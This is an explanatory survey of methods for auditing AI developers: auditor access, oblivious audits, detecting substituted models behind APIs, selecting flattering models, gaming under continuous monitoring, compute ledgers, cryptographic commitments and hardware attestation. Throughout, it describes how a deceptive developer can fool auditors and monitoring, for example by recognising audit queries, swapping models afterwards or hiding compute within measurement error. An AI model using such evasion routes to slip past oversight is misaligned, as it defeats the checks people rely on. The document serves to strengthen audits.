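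Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably address the security risks. They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. That argument is weak, and less persuasive than the specific safeguards, because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access, which is little evidence of how they weigh the drawbacks of deep access.

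**On-site review.** Auditors can work at the developer's offices on computers that the developer monitors, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Sensitive files then don't need to leave the company. But a developer that records which files the auditors open can infer what they suspect. Brundage and colleagues want test environments to prevent the audited party from observing or influencing the tests, which is hard to do when the developer closely monitors the auditors.

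A developer can let auditors run any analysis on a model without letting them copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access". Auditors can then fine-tune the model and inspect its internal numerical values, so fear of stolen weights doesn't justify limiting them to asking the model questions and reading its answers.

A **secure enclave** is a protected part of a processor that runs computations without revealing their contents to the machine's operator. An auditor could use one to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing her questions to the developer. This would protect both sides better than on-site review. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The method also requires all parties to be online at the same time, according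 to Charnock and colleagues.

**Restricted teams.** When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" can study the target's secrets while staying out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could similarly let only two or three named people see the most sensitive material, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Different people could also examine different parts of the company, so that nobody learns all its secrets. But if nobody sees the whole company, the team could make the abstraction errors that deep access is meant to prevent, so at least one lead auditor would need to see everything.

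A company could also rely on an internal audit department that reports to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists and giving different people different levels of access. In-house auditors pose less of a security risk, but the public has less reason to trust auditors who work for the company they audit.

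Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly, which could help protect customers' conversations. But METR's researchers at OpenAI missed errors in an AI's analysis for some time, even though they could check it against the original transcripts. Auditors who received only the summaries would have no way to check them.

The added security risk also depends on how many people already have access. If 600 employees can use a system and an auditor is as likely as an employee to leak its secrets, admitting six auditors raises the risk by about 1%. Auditors who work for several developers may be riskier than the average employee, but a company that trusts hundreds of employees with a system needs a specific reason to exclude six auditors who accept the same controls.

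An outsider can't easily tell whether a company is withholding information to protect a genuine secret or to avoid embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that independent mediators settle disputes over access quickly. They also propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds evidence without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do.

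## Audit methods that resist manipulation by the developer

Even an auditor with deep access to a model needs to know that it behaves the same way for her as for everyone else. A developer that recognises her questions could answer them carefully while still answering its customers as before, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only in laboratory tests. Researchers have looked for audit methods that prevent this or make it easier to catch. Much of their work concerns models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, because the mathematics is simpler than for a chatbot.

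### Why answers alone can't reveal a second model

Let f be the model that serves customers and g the model that answers the auditor. The auditor wants to know some property of f, such as the gap between its approval rates for men and women, so she sends a set of loan applications and calculates the gap from the answers. Apart from sampling error, her estimate is right for g. It is also right for f if the developer is honest, because f and g are then the same model, but a dishonest developer can answer her with a different model.

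One developer might use g for everybody, while another uses f for its customers but recognises the auditor's applications and answers them with g. The auditor receives identical answers from both, so she can't use them to tell the developers apart. Asking more questions doesn't help if the second developer recognises those too.

An auditor needs some knowledge that the developer doesn't control. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) represents this knowledge as a set of models that she would find believable, for example because they mostly agree with cases whose correct answers she has collected elsewhere. She then checks whether the model the developer shows her is both fair and believable. A developer that knows which models she finds believable can always pass by showing her a fair one from that set. The proof assumes only that the set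 contains a fair model, since otherwise she could have called the developer unfair without an audit. A public dataset therefore gives her no protection, and she has to keep her own cases secret. The developer then has to guess which false answers she will believe, and some of its guesses may contradict what she knows.

A developer could also answer truthfully during the audit and switch models afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied this case, assuming that the developer must repeat its old answers if the auditor asks the same questions again. They proved that if the developer's type of model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing questions beats picking them at random. With such a model, the answer to one question doesn't limit the answer to any other, so if the auditor has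 asked 400 of 10,000 possible questions, the developer can still change the other 9,600 answers. In their experiments, the more flexible kinds of model were also harder to audit robustly.

### Oblivious audits

Overseers have reportedly met this problem already. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. The company then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they turned up, which made its platform look cleaner than it was. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite this case and propose an audit in which the developer can't tell which questions count. Applied to loan decisions, it works as follows:

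1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 loan applications.
2. The developer runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a short code computed from the table, which doesn't reveal the answers but would expose any later change to them.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 applications at random and sends an encrypted request for each answer. The developer's computer combines each request with the whole table and returns an encrypted result that only she can read.
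4. She calculates the approval gap from the 400 answers and decides whether the developer passes.

The third step uses *private information retrieval*, a method for fetching an entry from a database without its owner learning which one. As long as the encryption holds, the developer can't learn which 400 applications she picked. She learns nothing about the other 1,600 answers, so the developer reveals no more than in an ordinary audit.

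Suppose the rules allow a gap of 10 percentage points, and the model approves 60% of men and 49% of women. In an ordinary audit of 200 men and 200 women, the developer can see all 400 applications, so it passes by approving 100 women instead of 98. In the oblivious audit, the developer has to alter the table of 2,000 answers without knowing which ones the auditor will read. If it approves ten more of the 1,000 women, the gap in the whole table is exactly 10 points, but about half of all random samples will show a larger one. To have roughly a 94% chance of passing, it would have to change about 80 answers.

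More changes are easier to catch. The auditor can include some *canaries*, questions for which she already knows the developer's normal answer, perhaps because she once asked them as an ordinary customer. If the developer changes a share a of its answers, and each of her k canaries has a probability q of escaping its notice, her chance of catching at least one changed answer is

1 − (1 − qa)^k.

With 50 canaries and q = 0.8, the auditor has an 18% chance of catching a developer that changed two of 400 answers and an 80% chance of catching one that changed 80 of 2,000.

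Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three public datasets, covering credit-card defaults, the re-arrest of criminal defendants and hateful posts. They assumed the developer wanted to hide half of the model's unfairness. With 50 canaries, the oblivious audit raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for racial unfairness in the re-arrest data, and from 20% to 36% for unfairness between men and women in the credit data. For unfairness between languages in the hateful posts, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. That gap was tiny and the smallest language group made up 8% of the posts, so a developer could hide the unfairness with very few changes.

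These figures probably overstate the improvement, because they are based on more changes than a clever developer might need for an 80% chance of passing. In the re-arrest example, Godinot and colleagues assume 156 changes, which remove the racial gap from the candidate set altogether. A normal approximation suggests that about 94 would be enough, which would lower the chance of detection from 90% to about 75%. That is only slightly better than the 68% of an ordinary audit.

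The encryption itself requires little computation. After some preparation, retrieving an answer took about a tenth of a second from a one-gigabyte table and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte one. The developer's main extra work is running its model on the whole candidate set.

A more basic limit is that the code lodged in advance shows that nobody altered the table later, but not that the answers came from the model customers use. The developer also knows the whole candidate set, so it can improve its answers only there, and if the set doesn't resemble real use, passing is weak evidence of how the model treats customers. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm a computation without revealing its contents, could address part of this but require more computation. Without them, the protection depends on the canaries, which are harder to use with a chatbot because it may answer the same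 question differently each time.

### Do users get the model that the auditor examined?

To check whether the developer gives auditors a different model from the one customers use, an auditor can put the same questions through the audit channel and through ordinary customer accounts. She can also ask volunteers to share answers they have already received, since the developer can't easily recognise those requests in advance. Chatbot answers are partly random, so two different answers don't prove that there are two models. She has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs in each source.

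Suppose the audited model refuses 70% of a set of borderline requests, and an auditor suspects that customers get a version that refuses only 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs about 93 answers from the audited model and 93 from the customer service. But if only one customer request in ten goes to the laxer version, the refusal rate for customers is 68% instead of 70%, and she needs about 8,400 answers from each. The required sample is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so a difference ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect.

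A company that offers a model can legitimately alter its answers without substituting another model. It may change the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the answers are, or give the model standing instructions that users don't see. A useful test has to tolerate these differences while still detecting a substitute.

Much of the recent evidence concerns companies that sell access to models through an API, an interface that lets other software send a model questions. A seller can save money by quietly using a cheaper model than the one it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers, which 187 academic papers had used. They tested eight models at each of three resellers with a fingerprinting method, which guesses a model's identity from its answers to fixed questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, the fingerprint matched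 a different model from the one advertised. At two of the resellers, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like a small open model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the methods on services they set up themselves, so they knew which ones were cheating. Fingerprinting missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest services. At that 3% rate, fewer than one of the 24 cases should have failed by accident. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, missed 19% and wrongly flagged 5%.

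Passing these tests doesn't show that a service is faithful. At one reseller, the fingerprint for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct, and the distribution test found no difference on mathematics or science questions. Yet the model got only about 37% of medical exam questions right through the reseller, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The distribution test found a difference when the researchers used harmful requests. They couldn't establish the cause, but a test's result evidently applies only to the kinds of questions it includes.

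A seller that uses a substitute model for only some answers is harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes checking whether each answer looks like a typical draw from the advertised model, and tries this on three commercial APIs. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted that test and the distribution test so that both tolerated the settings honest sellers use. Neither could then detect a substitute that wrote 10% of 200 short answers.

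Their own method looks for individual odd answers instead of a shift in the average. It needs a copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer would be from that model. The method first adjusts for temperature, which affects all the answers together, and then counts those that remain extremely surprising. It flags the seller if the count is higher than honest settings would normally produce. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was five in 200.

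The table shows how often the method caught a seller that substituted another model in 10% of those long answers.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | 100 answers | 200 answers | 400 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| The previous Qwen release, from an outside provider | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| The previous Qwen release, from the developer's own platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |

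Collecting 400 answers would give an auditor a 90% chance of detecting the second substitute. None of the sample sizes Mei and colleagues tried worked against the third. Even when the third substitute wrote a quarter of the answers, the chance of detecting it was at most 7%. They don't explain why the same release was so much harder to detect on one platform than on the other.

The method wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary honest services in at most 7% of audits. But it flagged another service, which openly adds its own instructions, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. A 200-question audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a specialised processor. The researchers work for a company and adapted the rival tests themselves, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison.

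The failure with the previous release is the most worrying result for AI safety audits. If a developer loosened one safeguard after an audit, the model would be almost identical to the audited one, and a test based on everyday questions might well miss the change. The auditor would do better to ask about the subjects the safeguard covers, as in the example of the borderline requests. If the model's weights were secret, she would also need the developer's cooperation to use Mei and colleagues' method, because she would have to run the audited version herself.

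### Picking a flattering model

A developer can also mislead an auditor while giving everyone the same model. Many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to exploit this. The developer can train a model normally and then alter it directly to get the answer it wants, or train many models by legitimate methods and keep whichever gives that answer.

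Chou and colleagues tested direct alteration on four public datasets on credit, income and re-arrest. They could reverse the decision for any person in the test group except one, without changing the other predictions and with almost no loss of accuracy. An auditor who can only question the model wouldn't notice, because the altered model answers consistently. But if the developer has to hand over its training data and code, the auditor can retrain the model and see that the result differs from the developer's version, or find the alteration in the code.

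Selective choice leaves no such evidence. The chosen model comes from the code and data that the developer discloses, so an auditor who repeats the training gets the same model, but she can't see the other models that the developer trained and discarded.

To find out how much a developer could achieve this way, Chou and colleagues trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each dataset. They kept only the models whose error was no more than 1% worse than that of the best model from an ordinary search, then counted the people whose decision was reversed by at least one of these alternative models.

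| Dataset | Decisions that an alternative model reversed | The same, with extra checks on accuracy and fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Re-arrest of defendants | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

Reversing different people's decisions may require different models, so these percentages don't mean that a developer could reverse 38% of decisions at once. The risk is greatest when a dispute depends on a single result, as in a lawsuit.

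A single estimate for a whole population can also be manipulated. In another experiment, the researchers estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. An ordinary search gave an estimate of 32%. By choosing among models of about equal accuracy, they could move it anywhere from −11%, which would mean climate change had reduced the risk, to 48%. Extra checks narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%, so a company facing a claim for damages could still have made its share of the blame appear close to zero.

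Chou and colleagues recommend that developers register the search in advance by committing to which models they will train and how they will choose among them. An auditor can then check that the final model came from that plan. Regulators already require such plans for the statistical analysis of drug trials, but Chou and colleagues found no such requirement for models in the ten fields whose rules they reviewed, which include insurance, hiring and credit scoring. A developer could still run the search privately first and then register a plan that leads to the model it likes, a weakness that Chou and colleagues don't discuss. The plan is more convincing if the developer registers it before it has the data.

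A company that updates its product every few weeks can't register every choice in advance. Chou and colleagues suggest that such companies keep dated versions, so that anyone reviewing a disputed decision can use the model that made it.

The experiments used tables of data about people and fires. Chou and colleagues warn that language models may behave differently. Training thousands of frontier models from scratch would be too expensive, but a developer can cheaply produce many variants of one model, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4, and pick the one that does best on a safety test.

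### Developers that adapt to continuous monitoring

Repeated audits give an auditor more chances to catch a developer, but they also give the developer more chances to learn what she checks. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports a figure, such as how well it moderates harmful content, in each of 12 rounds. In the rounds she checks, the auditor compares the reported figure with the true value and flags any gap too large for chance to explain.

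They tested five monitoring rules: a single audit, audits every third round, audits in randomly chosen rounds, regular audits with a minimum sample size, and audits that become more frequent after a suspicious result. In the main tests, the company knew the rules and any fixed schedule, including the randomly chosen rounds.

| Kind of gaming | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding a constant bias to every report | All five rules caught it |
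| Reporting the best of several defensible figures | Regular and random audits usually caught it within the first few rounds |
| Reporting out-of-date figures | Regular audits took more than twice as long to catch it |
| Basing the report on a smaller sample | Only the minimum sample size caught it |
| Reporting honestly only in audited rounds | No rule caught it while the company knew the schedule |

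A smaller sample helps the company because the auditor has to allow for more random variation. If the true figure is around 50%, she allows for an error of about 3 percentage points in a report based on 1,000 cases, and about 10 points in one based on 100. A bias of 5 points stands out in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. Checking every round wouldn't help, because each report would still fall within the allowed error. Requiring at least 500 cases solves the problem in this example, but it would also flag an honest company that had only 200 cases to report.

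Keeping the audit schedule secret let the auditor catch the company that was honest only when audited. Burnat and Davidson hid the randomly chosen audit rounds and ran the simulation 30 times, first with a company that always added the bias and then with one that guessed when the audits would come. The auditor caught both companies in every run. But these are only two simple strategies, and a more careful company might have cheated less often.

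Repeated checks, like larger samples, produce more false alarms. A stricter threshold can keep an honest company's overall risk of being falsely flagged at about 5%, but the regular audits then needed an average of 4.2 rounds, instead of 2.7, to catch a company that reported the best of several figures.

Burnat and Davidson warn that the setting is synthetic. They chose the numbers so that each kind of gaming would occur and didn't fit them to the behaviour of real companies. The simulated companies don't weigh gains against penalties or learn from being caught, so the results can't show how common such gaming is or which kind a real company would prefer. The simulated auditor also gets the true value whenever she checks, but an auditor who can only question a model that recognises her does not.

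## Records that show when something is missing

An AI developer that accurately describes five models has made a *correct* declaration, but the declaration is *complete* only if the developer has no other models. To detect undeclared models, an auditor has to start from something every model uses up, such as computing time, and check whether the declared models account for all of it. Nuclear inspectors do this with uranium and plutonium, and they learned in Iraq how much they could miss by checking only what a state had declared.

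### An undeclared programme in Iraq

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. For the first twenty years, inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites and assessed each site separately. In Iraq, they checked the highly enriched uranium that fuelled two research reactors. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on undeclared plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat that would enrich uranium with electromagnets.

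The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War had no hard information and only a few early leads from national governments, according to an account of the inspections by the IAEA. Those leads pointed to centrifuges, another way of enriching uranium. Iraq admitted the electromagnetic programme only during the third inspection, in July 1991, and the programme surprised many scientists, according to the IAEA's report on the samples it analysed.

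The old checks gave some protection to the declared fuel. Iraq had begun a crash programme that aimed to extract the enriched uranium from its reactor fuel by April 1991, but air raids stopped it that January. The IAEA judged that this would have been a "readily detectable" violation because inspectors knew how much fuel there should be, though they had no comparable figure for an undeclared plant.

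The treaty's inspection agreements already covered all of a state's nuclear material, and their drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what the state reported. But the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded in 1995 that before the war the IAEA had lacked the political backing and the money to look for secret sites. Soon after the war, the IAEA began to use its wider authority. In 1993 it asked to visit two more sites in North Korea because its findings there didn't match the country's first declaration. North Korea refused, and the IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council.

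In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its existing agreement. The state must then declare much more, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and have a laboratory analyse the dust. If it contains a particle of enriched uranium and the state has declared no enrichment at that site, the particle needs explaining. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. When both agreements are fully in force, the IAEA expects to be able to draw conclusions about undeclared activities as well as declared material.

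Such a conclusion is never certain. By December 1998, after seven years of unusually intrusive inspections, the IAEA had no major disarmament questions left in Iraq. But it was still unsure how complete its knowledge was, because documents on weapon design and centrifuges were missing, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

### Balancing the books on plutonium

Inspectors check declared material with *material balance accounting*. Over a fixed period, they calculate

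material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Scales and chemical analyses have errors, and some material sticks to pipes, so the balance is almost never zero, even at an honest plant. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and ends with a measured 560. The gap is 40 kilograms, five times the amount that might be enough for a bomb. But if the balance has a standard error of 80 kilograms, which is 1% of the year's receipts, chance alone would produce a gap of 40 kilograms or more about 31% of the time.

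To keep false alarms down to 5%, inspectors would investigate only gaps above about 132 kilograms. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 263 kilograms. Monthly balances are more sensitive because the same 1% error on a month's receipts is under 7 kilograms, so inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 22 kilograms. But if the errors are independent, twelve tests a year also create a 46% chance of at least one false alarm at a plant where nothing is missing. Inspectors therefore add seals and cameras, which can show whether anyone moved material between measurements.

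Inspectors can also use old records to work out how much nuclear material a state should have. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute, puts the total at seven devices, which the country had secretly dismantled by 1991. To check that South Africa had declared all its enriched uranium, inspectors compared the declared amount with the operating records of its enrichment plants.

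### A ledger for AI chips

*Compute accounting* applies the same idea to computing hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines it as measuring how much computing an operator did and checking that declared work accounts for a high fraction of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this method to show that it had not trained a model above a legal threshold. The developer would produce a verified receipt for every job, and the receipts would have to add up to the capacity of its data centres.

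Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity for 30 days (2.59 million seconds). The total is 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶, or about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Ledger for 30 days | Operations (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|
| Total done by the chips | 103.7 |
| Declared training | 60.0 |
| Declared use by customers | 32.0 |
| Declared research and testing | 9.6 |
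| Unexplained | 2.1 |

The unexplained 2% is about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer hiding this much every month would need about four years to complete a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the three American state laws. The ledger would therefore be good evidence against a secret frontier-scale run on these chips. But the unexplained operations in a single month could be enough for six runs the size of GPT-3.

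Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Retraining a model of a trillion parameters on 100 million tokens would need 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a three-thousandth of the gap. No realistic ledger could detect such a small amount, so the auditor has to check the safeguards on the model people are using.

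Even a 2% gap assumes better measurements than anyone can make today. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI chip's utilisation, the share of its peak speed that it achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job. If the chips in the example ran at 40.8% instead of 40%, that alone would account for 2% more work.

Another problem is that developers often have chips do the same calculation twice during training, because this can be more efficient than storing the first result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. If an auditor allows for the extra half, a developer that didn't repeat anything could hide 5 × 10²⁴ operations. If she makes no allowance, an honest developer may appear to be hiding something.

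Baker and colleagues describe three ways to draw up the balance.

| What the auditor compares | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Hours the chips were active, and hours the declared work would need if it ran efficiently | Honest but inefficient work leaves a gap |
| Operations estimated from power use and other measurements, and declared operations | The energy used per operation varies |
| Patterns of power use over time, and the patterns expected from declared jobs | Different work might produce the same pattern |

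If an auditor using the first method assumes that good engineers achieve 50% utilisation, an honest developer running at 40% can account for only 80% of its chips' hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor could help the developer run its chips more efficiently, or combine the methods.

### How much a power meter can rule out

A power meter outside the chip doesn't depend on accurate reports from the developer's hardware or software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading couldn't rule out if the operator was trying to deceive the auditor.

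For an Nvidia A100 chip, the upper limit on hidden computation was 116% of the chip's peak capacity for the declared type of arithmetic. The limit can exceed 100% because the chip does some types of arithmetic faster than others. In one constructed case, 41% stayed hidden, so the true limit is between 41% and 116%. When the auditor could impose the most restrictions, such as repeating the declared work under known conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

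The cluster in the example has a peak capacity of 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations a month. If the same percentages applied to it, a developer could hide a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than a month at 41%, or in under seven months at 5.9%. This is a long extrapolation, because the measurements come from single chips in a laboratory and Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter. They conclude that power readings alone constrain hidden computing only weakly. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium, with a horizon of less than a year. That assessment now looks optimistic for any version that relies mainly on power readings.

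### How a commitment exposes later changes

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the ledger since the work was done. A *cryptographic commitment* lets her check this without seeing the records in advance:

1. The developer runs a file through a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.
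2. The developer sends the code to an outside body, which records the date and keeps it.
3. During an audit, the developer hands over the file, and the auditor runs it through the same function.
4. If her code matches the stored one, the file hasn't changed since the developer lodged the code.

If there are only a few plausible versions of a file, someone could hash each of them and see which code matches. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, then revealing the number only during the audit.

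A developer with a million records can lodge one code instead of a million by hashing the records' codes together in pairs, hashing the results in pairs, and continuing until one code remains. The auditor can then check any record against that final code using only 20 other codes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If each record also has a serial number and contains the code of the one before it, deleting a record later will break the sequence.

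*AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype platform that automatically records how a model was trained. An engineer submits a training job, the platform hashes and signs the records, and outsiders can later check the resulting model against them. It handles only fairly simple models trained on tables or images.

A commitment shows only that a record hasn't changed since its code was lodged, so it wouldn't have exposed results that the Moscow laboratory's staff falsified from the start. The auditor needs another way to check whether the original record was true.

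### Recomputing part of a training run

During training, a model's weights change slightly at each of many thousands of steps. An auditor could check a training record by repeating the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original. In 2023 *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed checking random segments instead, by adapting an earlier method for proving who had trained a model:

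1. Before training, the developer commits to the settings and the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals and commits to each saved copy.
3. Afterwards, the auditor picks some of the intervals at random.
4. For each one, she loads the weights from its start, trains on the recorded data and checks whether she arrives at the weights saved at its end.

The auditor would recompute segments of the record on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so that the developer's secrets can't leak. If a record has 10,000 segments and 1% of them are false, recomputing a random 300 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, using 3% of the original computation. But if only one segment is false, her chance of finding it is 3%.

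Even a correct recomputation of an honest segment may not match the original bit for bit, because computers round numbers and the order of a sum can therefore affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 three times leaves 1,000, since each sum rounds back down. Adding the fours together first gives 12, and the total rounds to 1,010. Chips that divide up a calculation differently produce small discrepancies like this. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes this problem and notes that forcing chips to be consistent often slows them down considerably. It tries to reproduce the original chip's behaviour instead.

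The auditor can accept small differences, but a developer may be able to exploit that tolerance. Researchers have already produced false records that passed an earlier method, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* adapted. The paper acknowledges that no known version was both efficient and provably secure. It suggests, among other things, that auditors keep some of their tests secret, because a developer has to commit to its record before it knows how they will check it.

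More recent projects have tested the idea on working language models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick "fingerprints" of a model's behaviour with occasional recomputation. Liu and Sharma report minimal overhead for the developer when training models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their method also lets an auditor check whether particular data was or wasn't part of the run. *SciCheck* (2026) uses an AI model to judge whether a training record looks like it came from a genuine run, and also spot-checks short segments.

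The most exact check so far comes from the company Gensyn. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose training anyone can repeat step by step, with exactly the same result, on different kinds of ordinary hardware. Gensyn achieved this by fixing the order of operations that would otherwise vary. Auditors therefore don't have to allow for small differences between results, which a cheat could exploit. No single machine could repeat the whole run, so many independent auditors would each check some of the steps. But Gensyn published the data, the code and every saved copy of the weights, which a commercial frontier developer is unlikely to do.

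These models are tiny by frontier standards. Training 2 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/200,000 of the threshold in the state laws. Even a perfect record of one run can't show whether the developer also did another, so the auditor has to enter each verified run in the ledger and see how much of the chips' time remains unexplained.

### What a chip can vouch for

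If the developer's staff write the training record, they can leave a run out. With *hardware attestation*, the chip produces part of the record. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses this key to sign a statement of what software it is running. An auditor can check the signature with a matching public key, so the developer can't simply type in a false statement.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that a chip's built-in software pause at random moments and hash the part of the model in the chip's memory. The software would save the hash where only it could write, or send it to a trusted server. An auditor who later found the hash would ask the developer for the matching weights and the record of the training run that produced them. The timing has to be random because a developer who could predict it could briefly load a different model.

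However, a chip can't always identify the work it is running. Chips used for AI training also run climate simulations, for example, and in 2023 they had no straightforward way to detect training. The paper therefore predicted that some chips would have to be exempt at first.

A skilled attacker with physical access to the chip may also be able to extract its key or disable its checks. Most such attacks damage the chip, so physical inspection can help detect them. Inspection is less useful if the manufacturer has helped the developer by building in a hidden way to switch the logging off. Publishing the design of the security circuits would let outsiders look for such a weakness, but they would still have to confirm that the finished chip matched the design. Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible to get around on-chip checks and external sensors until much more research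 is done.

### Proof without disclosure

Recomputation exposes the model and data to whoever controls the computers. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove that a computation gave a particular result without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer's software rewrites the computation as a long series of additions and multiplications, encodes every step in a polynomial (a formula built from powers of a variable), and commits to that polynomial. The software must then give the polynomial's values at a few points that the developer can't choose. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. With about 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, a false computation would almost certainly fail the check.

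*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that must show its auditor that its approved model produced a credit score. The bank commits to the model and proves that this model produced the score from approved data, without showing the auditor the model's weights.

In tests on a desktop computer, a proof for a model with 110 parameters took about 0.6 seconds. Running the model normally took about 5 millionths of a second, so the proof took more than 100,000 times as long. Checking the proof took about 0.15 seconds. For image models with up to 3.5 million parameters, a proof took about eight seconds. If a proof took 100,000 times as long as the work itself, proving one month's work by the cluster in the ledger would occupy that cluster for more than 8,000 years, although the ratio varies with the method and the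 model.

The developer could instead prove a random sample of its answers. If it proved one in 1,000, the average computing time for the smallest model would fall to about 130 times that of normal use, but the auditor would have direct proof of only those answers. Scaramuzza and colleagues also tested this rate, but on streams of only 300 requests, which would contain less than one proof on average, so their measurements are a poor guide to the real computing time. Trusted hardware is much faster, taking 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as unprotected hardware in tests they cite on older image models, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

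*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the further training of an existing language model. The developer publishes commitments to the starting model, the data and the training rules, along with a proof that these produced the final model. An auditor who had approved the starting model could confirm how the developer had changed it. The proof wouldn't reveal whether the developer had also made a version without safeguards.

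As in the oblivious audit, the developer may run a different model for customers than the one it committed to. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest addressing this with attestation from the computers that serve the model.

### Chips that nobody declared

A developer could train a secret model on chips missing from the ledger, and its books could still balance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could find most data centres with at least 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 if nobody tried to hide them. Deliberately hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips could escape notice. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in under ten months, and 100,000 could do it in a month. According to the paper, hidden facilities are the part of verification most likely to become intractable as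 the amount of computing that matters gets smaller.

**A chip registry.** *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes an international registry of who owns each advanced AI chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so monitors could count the chips each one made. They would track each chip through packaging and sale, and if one disappeared, its last recorded holder would have to account for it. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may never locate them all.

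Data on power and sites can reveal buildings missing from the registry. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 10,000 of them draw 14 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice even if satellite images didn't reveal the site. Investigators could also compare the chip purchases and cloud rental bills in a company's accounts with the hardware it has declared. These checks work better against a company than against a government that controls the electricity supply and can keep its spending secret.

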